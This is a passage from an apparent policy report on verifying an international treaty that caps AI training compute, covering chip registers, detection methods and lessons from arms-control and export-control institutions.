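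If no method gives enough assurance, Scher and colleagues propose switching the chips off and having inspectors confirm that they stay off. This is technically simple but expensive for the owner, who therefore has a reason to cooperate with better monitoring.

### Searching for undeclared chips

Harack and colleagues describe negative claims as harder to prove than positive ones. A government can prove that it has a cluster by showing it to inspectors, but it can't prove that it has no others by showing them any single site.

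The most systematic approach is to balance the books. For each country, inspectors would calculate the number of chips that ought to be there:

expected stock = opening stock + production + imports − exports − destroyed chips

They would then compare the result with the register. Even a small discrepancy matters. If a country should have a million H100-equivalents and declares 980,000, the 2% gap may be a clerical error, or it may be 20,000 undeclared chips that could finish a training run of 10^24 FLOP in a day and a half.

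Chip production is the easiest quantity to check because few companies can make the parts. ASML of the Netherlands is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and two or three companies dominate the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Scher and colleagues propose tracking each chip through manufacture, testing, packaging and installation, and stopping production at any factory that inspectors cannot monitor. This would depend more on access to the factories than on new technology. The opening stock of chips is harder to check because owners bought and resold chips before anyone was tracking them, and some were smuggled.

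On-chip location checks could help keep records of chip locations accurate. A chip receives signals from servers in known places and replies using a secret digital key that identifies it. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. An owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer. However, anyone who extracts the key can have another device answer from the approved site.

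Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chip security of this kind, if it had to resist capable states, would take two to five years to develop. In November 2025, they knew of no significant progress since that estimate. They think adapting existing chips might take one or two years if inspectors were already tracking those chips.

National technical means require no help from the suspected state. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) point out in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that satellites can detect a data centre's cooling equipment and waste heat. Governments can also look for unexplained electricity use, large payments to chip suppliers or a sudden rise in imports. These methods are available today, but a state could hide a data centre by building it underground or inside a power station, or by pumping its heat into a lake. Scher and colleagues expect clusters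 of fewer than about 100 chips to be quite difficult to find, even for a government searching its own territory.

Any of the engineers, electricians and purchasing staff on a large training project might also report it. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews closer to ready than any of the devices, because they are fairly simple and have been used before. It is unclear how well they would work, since that depends on how many people know about a secret project and how loyal they are.

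Wasil and colleagues cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information. In one case, three people shared $83 million for revealing that Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money. An engineer in a secret state programme would be in much greater danger than a bank employee in New York, and might have no safe way to contact an inspector. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person interviews, so that staff would not have to initiate contact.

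Baker and colleagues argue that the parties could combine six largely independent methods, each of which could in principle verify compliance alone. If three independent methods each had a 40% chance of exposing a secret cluster, there would be a 78% chance that at least one of them would expose it. But the methods may not be independent in practice, because a small project that uses old chips and a few trusted officials is harder to detect through import records, satellite searches and the whistleblower programme alike.

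### How well governments file reports elsewhere

Other treaties suggest that many governments would file late or not at all. The Arms Trade Treaty requires each party to report its weapons exports and imports by 31 May every year. In late August, Nijs (2026) of the treaty's secretariat presented its figures for 2025 in *Status of Reporting*. Governments had filed 70 of the 115 reports due (61%), and the share filed on time was 41%.

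Some of the missing reports will arrive later. Only 54% of the reports for 2020 had come in by the next annual conference, but the figure has since risen to 75%. The share filed has still fallen over the long term, from 87% of the reports due for 2015 to 69% for 2024. The number of reports grew from 53 to 78 over that period, but the number of governments required to file grew faster.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification system. Its parties instead exchange yearly reports, called confidence-building measures, on matters such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. Participation is rising. CBW Events (2025), which covers meetings about chemical and biological weapons, gives 106 reports for 2023, 113 for 2024 and 101 by mid-August 2025. The convention has 189 parties, so about two-fifths send nothing in a typical year.

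Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) must notify one another of their subsidies every two years. World Trade Scanner's *WTO Flags Poor Subsidy Reporting Compliance, Urges Transparency* reports that 100 of the 166 members had not filed for 2025 when the subsidies committee met in spring 2026. Eighty members, nearly half, had still not filed for 2021.

Under the Paris Agreement, governments had to submit new national climate plans by 10 February 2025. About seven months later, 57 of 194 had done so. More than a hundred had filed by the end of that year's climate conference in November. Many governments therefore seem to have worked towards the conference instead of the legal deadline. If the same happened with chips, many governments would submit their registers just before a yearly review meeting, and inspectors would have little time to examine them.

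A government can also file on time and reveal very little. According to Control Arms' *Transparency and Reporting* (2026), 68% of the parties to the Arms Trade Treaty had submitted a report for 2024, but only 23% had submitted one with enough detail to be meaningfully transparent. About two-thirds of the reports therefore fell short, though Control Arms is a coalition that campaigns for stricter arms controls, and its standard may be demanding. In a chip agreement, a reporting form that rejected entries without a model, quantity and location would prevent the emptiest reports.

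A short report can also be accurate. The United States has complained that many missing WTO documents are "nil notifications", in which a member states that it has nothing to declare (World Trade Scanner's *WTO Goods Council Debates Tariff Rules, Trade Concerns and Multilateral Trade Reforms*). If a government sends nothing, nobody can tell whether it has no subsidies or has failed to report them. A chip agreement should therefore require countries without large clusters to say so in a one-line report. This would take them almost no effort, and the later discovery of a large cluster would be a clear case of false reporting.

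Filing rates don't show whether reports are accurate. The Soviet Union submitted reports under the Biological Weapons Convention from 1987 while running a large secret weapons programme, which President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. For *BWC confidence-building measures*, Shearer, Potter and colleagues interviewed 53 experts, who raised doubts about whether the reports were accurate and complete and noted how little they are analysed. A technical secretariat for chips would need staff to compare the registers as well as collect them.

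When a government does not file, reviewers have to work out whether it is unable or unwilling to. Some governments lack the staff. In 2026, the WTO held a workshop for officials from developing countries who prepare subsidy notifications. According to CBW Events, delegates discussing the biological weapons returns in August 2025 warned that asking for more detail would probably reduce the number of returns, and that an online-only system might exclude some countries.

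Unwillingness is easier to recognise when a government plainly has the information. The Stimson Center's *Private ATT Reporting* (2025) examined states that had kept their first Arms Trade Treaty reports from the public. At least 83% of them had already published information about their arms transfer controls under a separate United Nations programme, so a lack of staff or data cannot explain their choice, and the need for secrecy explains little of it. Inspectors can also test willingness by offering to count a government's chips for it. If the government still files nothing, the reason is probably political.

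Lack of capacity should matter less for the largest holders of AI chips. The American and Chinese governments can afford the staff, and most of the chips in their countries belong to companies that already keep inventories. Small countries could have more difficulty, but the parties would need reports from them too, because a company that wanted to hide a cluster would prefer a country that doesn't count its chips.

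The duty to report changes also needs a precise trigger. Parties to the Arms Trade Treaty must update their initial report on national controls "when appropriate". Nijs found that only eight of the 94 governments that have filed an initial report have updated it. Some may have had no changes to report, but the wording lets each government decide whether an update is needed. A requirement to give 14 days' notice before any transfer leaves less to each government's discretion.

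### Secrecy as a design problem

Some governments would object to the reports because of what rivals could learn from them. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that an agreement needs enough monitoring to show that a state is complying, but the same monitoring may reveal weaknesses that an enemy could exploit. A deal is possible only if some level of monitoring can verify compliance without putting the state's security at too much risk. Otherwise, two governments will keep arming even if both would benefit from limits. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, in great-power rivalry between the world wars and in the Cold War.

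The register in Scher and colleagues' draft gives the location of every large cluster, under an agreement that in some circumstances permits attacks on clusters. They want the locations known so that parties can quickly disable a violator's chips. A government that feared an attack on a false pretext would see the register as a list of targets.

Baker is more optimistic about locations. Nearly all states have told the IAEA where their nuclear energy facilities are, and Washington and Moscow told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Rivals can also find the largest data centres without a register. But Washington and Moscow both had missile submarines hidden at sea, so disclosing their bases didn't put their whole arsenals at risk. A country with all its AI chips in a few declared buildings would have no hidden reserve.

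The contents of the machines are probably more sensitive than their location. Scher and colleagues would have inspectors examine training code and data under supervision, log what they read, and ban them from taking storage devices away. These rules protect large files but can't stop an inspector from remembering an idea. For military and intelligence sites, the proposal would give foreign inspectors less physical access and rely more on automated checks. This concession may be unavoidable, but it gives a cheating government a reason to call its illegal cluster a military one.

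Privacy-preserving checks are meant to answer a specific question without revealing anything else. A check on a training run could work like this:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the model and gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of each copy. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and it does not reveal the contents.
2. Inspectors later choose a few stretches of the run at random.
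3. The developer loads the saved copies, code and data for those stretches into a secure data centre that both governments have examined.
4. The machines there repeat the training steps and compare the results with the fingerprints.
5. Inspectors learn only whether they match.

Harack and colleagues propose a scheme like this, with special monitoring hardware in ordinary data centres and a jointly verified data centre for the confidential calculations. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that recent chips can run agreed code on private data and release only the result, but that this protection is probably not secure against every state. Each government would also have to be confident that the other had not hidden a backdoor in the shared machines. Nobody has yet shown that two rival powers can do this in a way both accept.

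Privacy-preserving checks protect the state under inspection, but a state that reports someone else's violation also has secrets to protect. A government with good intelligence about a secret facility may keep quiet because publishing a photograph or an intercepted call could reveal how it was obtained, a problem Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson study in *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019). An international body can solve this problem if it can receive the information, act on it and keep it from spreading. Carnegie and Carson found that after the IAEA became better at protecting intelligence, governments shared more with it and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities. A drawback, they note, is that the governments with the best intelligence gain influence over what the agency investigates.

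Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the technical body would share information about declared training runs with both Washington and Beijing. If the parties applied the same rule to intelligence tips, an American report of a secret cluster in China would also reach the Chinese government, which might identify the source. The United States would therefore have good reason to withhold the tip. The drafters could let the Director-General keep the origin of a tip confidential and share only what inspectors later found at the site. If the tip concerned a declared data centre, inspectors could add it to the next random batch, and its owner could not be sure why they had come. They could not disguise a visit to an undeclared data centre, because the government would learn from the request that somebody knew about the building.

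## What does arms control show about standing commissions and review conferences?

When inspectors find a false entry in a chip register, somebody has to decide whether it is a mistake or a breach and how to respond. In arms control, governments have given these decisions to commissions where two rival states meet in private, to technical agencies with governing boards, to conferences of all the parties, and in one case to a committee with strict deadlines. None of these bodies has dealt with a limit on training compute, but their records show how long these decisions take and what happens when a member stops cooperating.

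### A private commission of two rivals

In December 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union created the Standing Consultative Commission to look after the arms agreements they had signed that year. These included the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted defences against missiles, and an interim agreement that froze the number of missile launchers. Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner, explained the commission's work to senators at a closed hearing, later published as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979).

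The commissioners considered questions about compliance, agreed on procedures for dismantling weapons and could discuss amendments. Each government sent a commissioner, a deputy and as many advisers as it wanted. By September 1979 they had completed 15 sessions, a little over two a year, and had carried out the first of the reviews that the ABM Treaty required every five years. The proceedings stayed private unless both commissioners agreed to publish them. Buchheim thought the privacy made the discussions fairly candid, though he acknowledged that Americans generally prefer openness. The US government compensated by informing congressional committees of any specific understanding the commission reached.

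Most of the work was technical. The ABM Treaty mentioned test ranges without defining them, so the Standing Consultative Commission agreed that the term covered any range with at least one anti-missile launcher or radar for testing. A chip commission would face many similar questions, such as whether two rooms of servers form one cluster.

Early complaints about compliance also ended quietly. In 1973 the Americans asked about unfamiliar silos under construction in the Soviet Union. The Soviets replied that they were launch-control centres, and the Americans dropped the matter once construction had gone far enough to support that answer. The Soviets complained that shelters over American missile silos blocked the view from satellites, and the Americans made the shelters smaller. In 1976 Soviet officials admitted, before anyone accused them, that they were late in dismantling 41 old launchers.

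The commission had much less success with a radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed large early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards, because one further inside could help guide a nationwide missile defence. In the early 1980s the United States detected the Krasnoyarsk radar under construction far from any permitted site. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) says that the Soviets had apparently chosen the location for convenience. The Soviet government claimed that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed, and suggested a definition of the country's periphery that would have made the site legal.

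The Americans raised the radar in the commission in 1983 and publicly accused the Soviet Union in 1984. Podvig and Woolf doubt that the radar had much military value. They add that the accusation helped President Ronald Reagan's administration answer critics of its own missile-defence programme, which was incompatible with the same treaty. Stefanovich (2020), in a reply to their paper, points out that the Soviets had a grievance too, because the United States was upgrading its radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England. The Reagan administration also had little faith in the commission. Everard, in *Arms Control Discourse*, describes how it played down the commission's role between 1981 and 1985, while accusations of cheating made in the press left the commissioners less room for useful discussion.

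The prospect of losing other agreements eventually persuaded the Soviet government to act. American officials told Moscow that new treaties on strategic weapons would be impossible until it corrected the violation, according to New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance*. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records that, before the ABM Treaty's third five-yearly review, the Soviet negotiator Viktor Karpov privately conceded that the radar was in the wrong place and hinted that his government might destroy it. In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister publicly admitted the violation, and the government then dismantled the radar.

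Podvig and Woolf conclude that resolving compliance disputes often depends more on politics than on technical evidence. The United States and Russia settled an argument over a new Russian multi-warhead missile under START, but they failed to settle one over a Russian cruise missile under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, and that treaty collapsed in 2019. A commission of this kind cannot rule against a member. Each government judges the other's compliance for itself, and the commission helps them find a solution if both want one.

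The United States and the Soviet Union could tolerate this because they designed their monitoring to detect a militarily significant violation early enough to respond. A radar like the one at Krasnoyarsk takes years to build and cannot be moved, so six years of argument over it did little harm to American security. A similar argument about a cluster of 1,000 chips would be pointless after a month, because the training run would be over.

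### New START with and without its commission

New START gave the same job to a Bilateral Consultative Commission, which had to meet at least twice a year. Each year, it decided how many missile tests the two sides would share telemetry (the flight data a missile transmits) from. Delegates signed one such decision in February 2013, according to the US State Department's *Fifth Session of the Bilateral Consultative Commission Under the New START Treaty* (2013). The commission could also change technical rules in the treaty's protocol, and its sixth agreement modified the telemetry procedure. An AI agreement would need a body with similar power to change its chip-conversion table and reporting forms.

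Some disagreements stayed on the commission's agenda for years. Russia complained that it could not confirm that launchers the Americans had converted were incapable of returning to nuclear use. The Americans replied that they had followed the agreed procedures. FAS's *Despite Obfuscations, New START Data Shows Continued Value Of Treaty* reported in 2019 that the commission was still discussing the issue.

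Meanwhile, the inspections and data exchanges continued. In 2011 each country carried out all 18 inspections it was allowed, and by early 2019 the two had completed 294 inspections and exchanged 17,516 notifications, according to FAS. Twice a year each side declared its total number of deployed warheads and the number at each base. During one type of inspection, the host declared how many warheads were on each missile at the base, and the inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads. Chip inspectors could copy this method by asking an operator to declare the contents of every hall in a data centre and then counting the chips in one of them.

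The inspections stopped in March 2020 because of COVID-19. Both governments agreed to stop them and to suspend the commission's meetings, according to NTI's *The End of New START*. The inspections never resumed. The Americans tried to restart them in 2022, but Russia refused one in August and postponed a commission meeting in November. President Putin announced in February 2023 that Russia was suspending the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine. When the Americans asked for an emergency session of the commission the next month, Russia refused.

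Russia then stopped sending data and notifications, and the United States withheld its data from March 2023 and its notifications from June. According to the US State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), US officials were highly confident that Russia had not gone far above the limits in 2024. But Russia had been close to the cap of 1,550 deployed warheads when it last reported. Officials thought it might have exceeded the cap by a small number for part of the year, and they could not certify that it was complying.

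Russia had promised to keep to the limits, and apparently it largely did. Chatham House's *The US and Russia’s nuclear weapons treaty is set to expire* (2026) argued that the expectation of compliance was still shaping behaviour almost three years after the suspension. This may be right, but missiles and submarines take years to build and are visible to satellites, so neither side could have expanded its forces quickly in secret anyway.

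New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered in September 2025 to observe its limits for another year, and Trump had said this sounded like a good idea, but the United States had not formally replied by the time the treaty expired (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Within hours of the expiry, Trump called for a new and better treaty.

A chip agreement would suffer more than arms control did from a breakdown in data exchange. Three years after the last exchange, American analysts could still build on old Russian declarations because the forces had changed slowly. At the rate the UN Scientific Advisory Board gives, frontier training compute grows about 64-fold in three years, and a chip register that old would describe only a small, outdated part of the stock. Analysts would also know little about small violations, which matter more when a few thousand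 chips can train a banned model.

Two governments that suspend inspections for a good reason, such as the pandemic in 2020, could as a precaution set a date on which inspections resume unless both agree to extend the break. Such a date would not have stopped Russia from leaving the system in 2023, but Russia would have had to refuse inspections openly in 2020 or 2021, before the war in Ukraine made a breakdown harder to repair.

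### Agencies with inspectors and a board

Technical agencies have inspectors of their own and a board that can reach a verdict without the accused government's consent. The IAEA is the most familiar model. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, describe how it is organised. A finding against a state takes this route:

1. Inspectors find something that does not match the state's declarations, and the agency asks for an explanation.
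2. If the answer is inadequate, the Director General reports to the Board of Governors.
3. The Board, made up of 35 states, decides whether the state has broken its obligations. Thirteen seats belong to states with advanced nuclear technology, and the agency's full membership elects the other 22 for two-year terms.
4. The Board can refer the case to the UN Security Council, which has the power to impose sanctions or authorise force.

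The Board usually decides such cases by a simple majority, and no member has a veto. The United States, China and Russia can block action afterwards in the Security Council. But the Board can still issue an adverse finding against a state, based on evidence from international staff, even if a great power wants to protect it. Under MIRI's draft treaty, by contrast, one council member could prevent both the inspection and the finding.

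The process can be slow. An Iranian opposition group revealed secret nuclear sites in August 2002, and the IAEA soon confirmed that Iran had broken its reporting duties. The Board did not formally declare this until September 2005, by 22 votes to 1 with 12 abstentions, and referred Iran to the Security Council in February 2006. Much of the delay was deliberate, because Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran and wanted to keep referral as a threat. A board of governments can always delay a finding for diplomatic reasons, however quickly its inspectors work.

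The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has a similar structure. All 193 parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention belong to it and elect its 41-member Executive Council. A party that suspects another can request a challenge inspection, which the suspected state cannot refuse. The inspection goes ahead unless at least 31 of the 41 council members, or three-quarters, vote within 12 hours to stop it. The drafters of a compute treaty could copy this rule, since it gives some protection against frivolous requests without letting one or two governments block an inspection.

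No party is known to have used this right, probably because a request would be a serious public accusation and a failed search would embarrass the accuser. In Syria, the OPCW relied on special investigation teams. In April 2020 one team concluded that the Syrian air force had used chemical weapons in three attacks in March 2017. The council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons. Syria did not, and in April 2021 the conference of all parties voted to suspend Syria's voting rights. Russia opposed the decision but could not veto it. The penalty came four years after the attacks and did little material harm to the Syrian government.

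The IAEA and the OPCW are cheap by the standards of the AI industry. The IAEA has about 2,500 staff and a regular budget of a little over €400 million a year. About €160 million of that pays for safeguards, its inspection system, which covers roughly 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations at an average of about €120,000 each. The same €160 million would have bought around 6,000 H100s at 2025 prices. The OPCW has about 500 staff and spends roughly €80 million a year. Baker estimates that the direct cost of inspecting large AI data centres would be no higher than that of nuclear inspections. Money is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle, though an agency would have to compete with AI companies for the few people who can read training code.

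### Adding nerve agents to a treaty

The Chemical Weapons Convention also provides a rare example of parties updating a technical list. Its schedules, which are lists of chemicals, determine what states must declare and what the OPCW inspects. When the convention took effect in 1997, the schedules omitted the Novichok nerve agents, which Soviet chemists had developed in secret, and the parties did not add them for more than two decades.

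In March 2018 attackers used a Novichok against a former Russian spy, Sergei Skripal, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. That October the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of these chemicals to the strictest schedule. Russia, which denied responsibility for the attack, responded by proposing its own list.

The convention has a shortened procedure for technical changes like these, which does not require ratification. The Director-General evaluates a proposal within 60 days, and the Executive Council has 90 days from receiving it to make a recommendation. The change is then approved unless a party objects within another 90 days, in which case the conference of all parties decides. The council supported the three governments' proposal in January 2019. That November, the conference adopted it by consensus together with a revised version of the Russian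 proposal, and the new entries took effect on 7 June 2020.

The additions were the first in the convention's history, and they came while the main governments were accusing each other of serious crimes. Russia could accept them partly because the decision also included chemicals it had proposed. In a chip agreement, rival governments might similarly agree to count a new processor if both sides' products went through the same test.

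The delay did less damage than it might have, because the convention bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, listed or not. Using a Novichok in 2018 was therefore already illegal, and the schedules only affected reporting and routine checks. Drafters of a compute agreement could likewise combine a general ban on training a dangerous class of system with a separate technical list that tells companies what to report. The general ban would be harder to apply to AI, because researchers disagree about which models are dangerous, while chemists can say whether a substance is toxic.

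### The Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conferences

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) bars nearly all of its 191 parties from ever acquiring nuclear weapons and requires the five recognised nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. The parties hold a review conference every five years and by custom adopt a final document only by consensus.

Parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) agreed on a final document at their review conferences in 1975, 1985, 2000 and 2010, and failed to in 1980, 1990, 2005, 2015, 2022 and 2026. In 1995 they could not agree on a review of the treaty's operation but extended the treaty indefinitely. The recent failures had narrow immediate causes. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that in 2015 the United States objected to a plan for a conference on banning weapons of mass destruction from the Middle East.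 In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant.

The 2026 conference met in New York for four weeks, ending on 22 May. Israel and the United States had attacked Iranian nuclear facilities, and the IAEA Board had found that Iran was breaking its safeguards obligations. The American delegation insisted that the final document state that Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and complained that the drafters had removed criticism of the attacks. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Viet Nam, did not put the text forward because he saw no consensus for it.

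The search for consensus had already weakened the document. It shrank from 13 pages to eight, and Viet dropped paragraphs on North Korea and Zaporizhzhia, apparently because Russia objected. The five nuclear powers were among the states under review, and Flatoff and Kimball write that they worked together to remove specific commitments on reducing their own arsenals, though they disagreed about much else.

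The United States proposed saving the section on improving future reviews by adopting it separately. Russia and China objected, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), and Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) reports that Iran did too. The measures lost included a plan for delegates to discuss the nuclear powers' national reports face to face at the next conference, in 2031.

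Failed review conferences have had no obvious effect on the treaty's daily operation, although Viet called a third failure "disastrous for this regime" and the American delegate suggested that review conferences might have lost their relevance. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, noted after the conference that all legal obligations remained in force. IAEA inspectors work under separate agreements with each state, which do not depend on a conference document, and they kept working after the failures of 1980, 1990, 2005 and 2015. The agency's powers grew during the 1990s because it had failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme.

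The largest setbacks to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) had causes other than failed review conferences. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003, less than three years after a successful conference. Inspections in Iran broke down in 2025 because of war and Iran's response to it. Agreeing on a final document also does not seem to achieve much. The parties agreed on 13 disarmament steps in 2000 and a 64-point action plan in 2010, but the nuclear powers left most of their disarmament promises unfulfilled. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, judges that governments still support the treaty in words but follow through weakly.

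The damage may build too slowly to appear in a count of inspections. States without nuclear weapons accepted the treaty in return for progress on disarmament, and the conference is where they can press for it. If enough of them conclude that the nuclear powers will never make that progress, some may resist stronger inspections or consider leaving the treaty, though nobody can yet measure how close they are to doing so.

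The NPT's record is a reason to keep chip inspections legally separate from the review conference, so that a dispute over wording cannot interrupt them. It is also a reason not to give such a conference sole control of a threshold. The NPT conference last agreed a document in 2010, and its next chance to do so is in 2031. A compute cap that only a consensus conference could change might have stayed fixed for those 21 years.

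### The Iran deal's committee and its deadlines

The 2015 Iran nuclear deal limited Iran's nuclear programme in exchange for sanctions relief. Its Joint Commission had eight members: Iran, the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union. The negotiators knew that Iran might delay inspectors and that Russia or China might protect it in the Security Council, so they set deadlines for both situations.

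Under the Iran nuclear deal, if Iran refused the IAEA access to a suspicious site, the two had 14 days to reach an arrangement. The deal's commission then had seven days to decide what Iran should do, by a vote of at least five of its eight members, and Iran had three days to comply. The United States and the Europeans held five votes, so Iran, Russia and China together could not block a decision. Supporters of the deal argued that the maximum delay of 24 days was short enough because nuclear material leaves traces that inspectors can detect much later. Chips leave no such traces, and an operator could remove 1,000 of them and wipe the storage in a weekend. A compute agreement would therefore need access within hours or days, or monitoring that is already in place.

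A complaint that a party was breaking the deal followed a different timetable. The commission had 15 days to resolve it, and foreign ministers or a three-member advisory board had another 15. If that failed, the commission had five days to consider the board's opinion. A dissatisfied party could then stop meeting its own obligations or notify the Security Council. Once notified, the Council had 30 days to vote to keep the UN's old sanctions lifted, or they would return, an arrangement that became known as snapback. Any permanent member could bring the sanctions back by vetoing continued relief, but none could use its veto to protect the accused state, as it can in an ordinary sanctions vote.

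In principle, the whole process could take 65 days. In practice, the United States left the deal in May 2018 without going through the dispute procedure, while IAEA reports still showed Iran complying. Iran began exceeding the deal's limits in 2019. Britain, France and Germany started the dispute procedure in January 2020, then extended the time for talks and did not take the case to the Council. The United States tried to restore the sanctions itself later that year, but most Council members held that it had given up that right by leaving.

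The three European governments notified the Council on 28 August 2025, only seven weeks before their right to do so expired. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions. The sanctions returned on 27 September despite opposition from Russia and China, which joined Iran in rejecting the result as legally invalid. The formal return of sanctions therefore did not guarantee that every country would enforce them.

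The deadlines worked once a government chose to use them, and the default overcame opposition that would have stopped a normal sanctions resolution. But no government was required to start the process, and by the time the sanctions returned, the limits they were meant to protect had largely collapsed. The committee also had no way to deal with its most powerful member leaving.

Snapback only works if the parties have suspended a measure that they can restore. In a chip supply deal, the supplier could lift export controls on condition that they return after 30 days unless a joint committee votes otherwise. A treaty between the United States and China would need a comparable penalty that both sides would be willing to trigger, perhaps the return of tariffs or of restrictions on chipmaking equipment. The penalty would also have to take effect sooner, since a banned training run can finish within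 30 days.

The table below compares how long some of these decisions took. The last column shows how much a fixed compute cap would have loosened in that time if algorithms and data had improved threefold each year.

| Case | Start | End | Time taken | Loosening of a compute cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk radar | Americans raise it in the commission, 1983 | Soviet admission, October 1989 | About 6 years | About 700x |
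| Iran's secret sites | Public exposure, August 2002 | Referral to the Security Council, February 2006 | 3.5 years | 47x |
| Syria's chemical attacks | Attacks, March 2017 | Loss of voting rights, April 2021 | 4 years | About 90x |
| Novichok agents | Proposal, October 2018 | Schedules change, June 2020 | 20 months | 6x |
| UN sanctions on Iran | European notice, 28 August 2025 | Sanctions return, 27 September 2025 | 30 days | 1.1x |

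Only the process for restoring sanctions on Iran had a fixed deadline, 30 days, for an outcome if members disagreed. That doesn't count the more than five years in which the Europeans held back from starting the process.

### Whether nuclear comparisons are a good guide

Several researchers doubt that nuclear or chemical treaties can teach much about AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from the nuclear field and collects the main objections. Governments controlled nuclear technology from the start, whereas private companies build most advanced AI. AI changes faster than institutions can respond. It is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy, and its software is hard to monitor. Anyone with a copy of a trained model can make more copies, which is not possible with a stolen warhead. Governments also lack a shared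 view of AI's dangers comparable to the one about nuclear weapons that followed the bombing of Hiroshima.

Arms control inspections already cover private companies, which weakens the objection about private ownership. Most of the chemical industry is private, and before the pandemic the OPCW carried out about 240 inspections of industrial sites a year. Companies accepted them partly because the Chemical Weapons Convention protects confidential business information. AI companies may resist more strongly because their secrets are more valuable and easier to steal.

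Slowness is a more serious problem, judging by the table. An AI body that followed the older bodies' timetables would usually act too late. Software is also easy to copy, which limits what any of these institutions could achieve after a breach. Other countries could see the Soviet Union tear down its radar, but they could not be sure that a government that deleted a model had kept no copy.

Governments that don't share a view of the danger might never reach an agreement. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. By that reasoning, a good committee design is of little use until the American and Chinese governments both want limits. Podvig and Woolf's account of the 1980s and early 1990s is consistent with this. They hold that the deepest arms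 cuts followed an improvement in relations rather than causing it.

Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the technologies differ. Older treaties give researchers terms to describe problems precisely, and researchers can also learn from methods that would fail for AI. She finds that many of the authors she reviewed oppose copying the IAEA but would combine functions from several institutions. On this view, procedures may transfer where whole institutions do not. For example, the rule that an inspection goes ahead unless 31 of 41 members stop it does not depend on the properties of chemicals, and inspectors can pick a server hall at random as easily as a missile. Private meetings could also help officials admit a mistake about chips, as they did with the 41 launchers.

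This history supports only limited conclusions, because there are few cases and no way to know how the Cold War would have gone without the Standing Consultative Commission. Governments also chose these bodies partly because they already expected to cooperate, which makes the bodies look more effective than they were.

Baker, who is more optimistic than most, notes that each of the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of a weaker one. The IAEA began with research reactors before it inspected all of a country's nuclear facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. He suggests starting with a limited system for AI whose powers can expand quickly if governments become more worried. Officials from two countries might first exchange data on a few large commercial data centres and settle small disputes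 about counting, so that they have working procedures before they try to limit training.

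## What do export control regimes show about keeping technology lists current?

Members of export control regimes have more practice at revising technical limits than the parties to any arms treaty. These supplier countries share a list of sensitive goods, software and know-how that their exporters need a licence to sell abroad, but the regimes don't restrict what members build at home. They are therefore more comparable to a training cap in how limits are revised than in what countries promise.

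### From a proposal to a licence

The Wassenaar Arrangement, based in Vienna, is the main regime for conventional arms and for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Suppose the Dutch government wants its 42 members to control a new type of AI chip. The proposal goes through five stages:

1. The Dutch government drafts an entry, with the technical parameters that decide which chips it covers, and sends it to the other members.
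2. An Experts Group of specialists from the member governments argues over the wording, the chip's military value and whether buyers could get it elsewhere.
3. The plenary, in which every member sits, adopts the entry if nobody objects. According to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, it normally meets once a year, in December.
4. Each member writes the entry into its own law.
5. National officials decide on licence applications, and customs officers and prosecutors pursue exporters who ship without a licence.

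The fourth stage takes the European Union most of a year. The European Commission amends the EU list by delegated act, the same procedure it would use to change the AI Act's compute threshold. For the list, however, the period for objections is two months, extendable to four. According to the dates in its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), the Commission amended the list six times between October 2021 and September 2025. The changes that the regimes adopted in 2023 appeared in the EU's official journal in November 2024.

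The earlier stages can take much longer. Adding a technology to the Wassenaar list can take up to three years, according to *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. With another year for national law, a fixed compute cap would loosen about 80-fold over the four years, even at threefold yearly progress.

### CoCom and the ageing of computer limits

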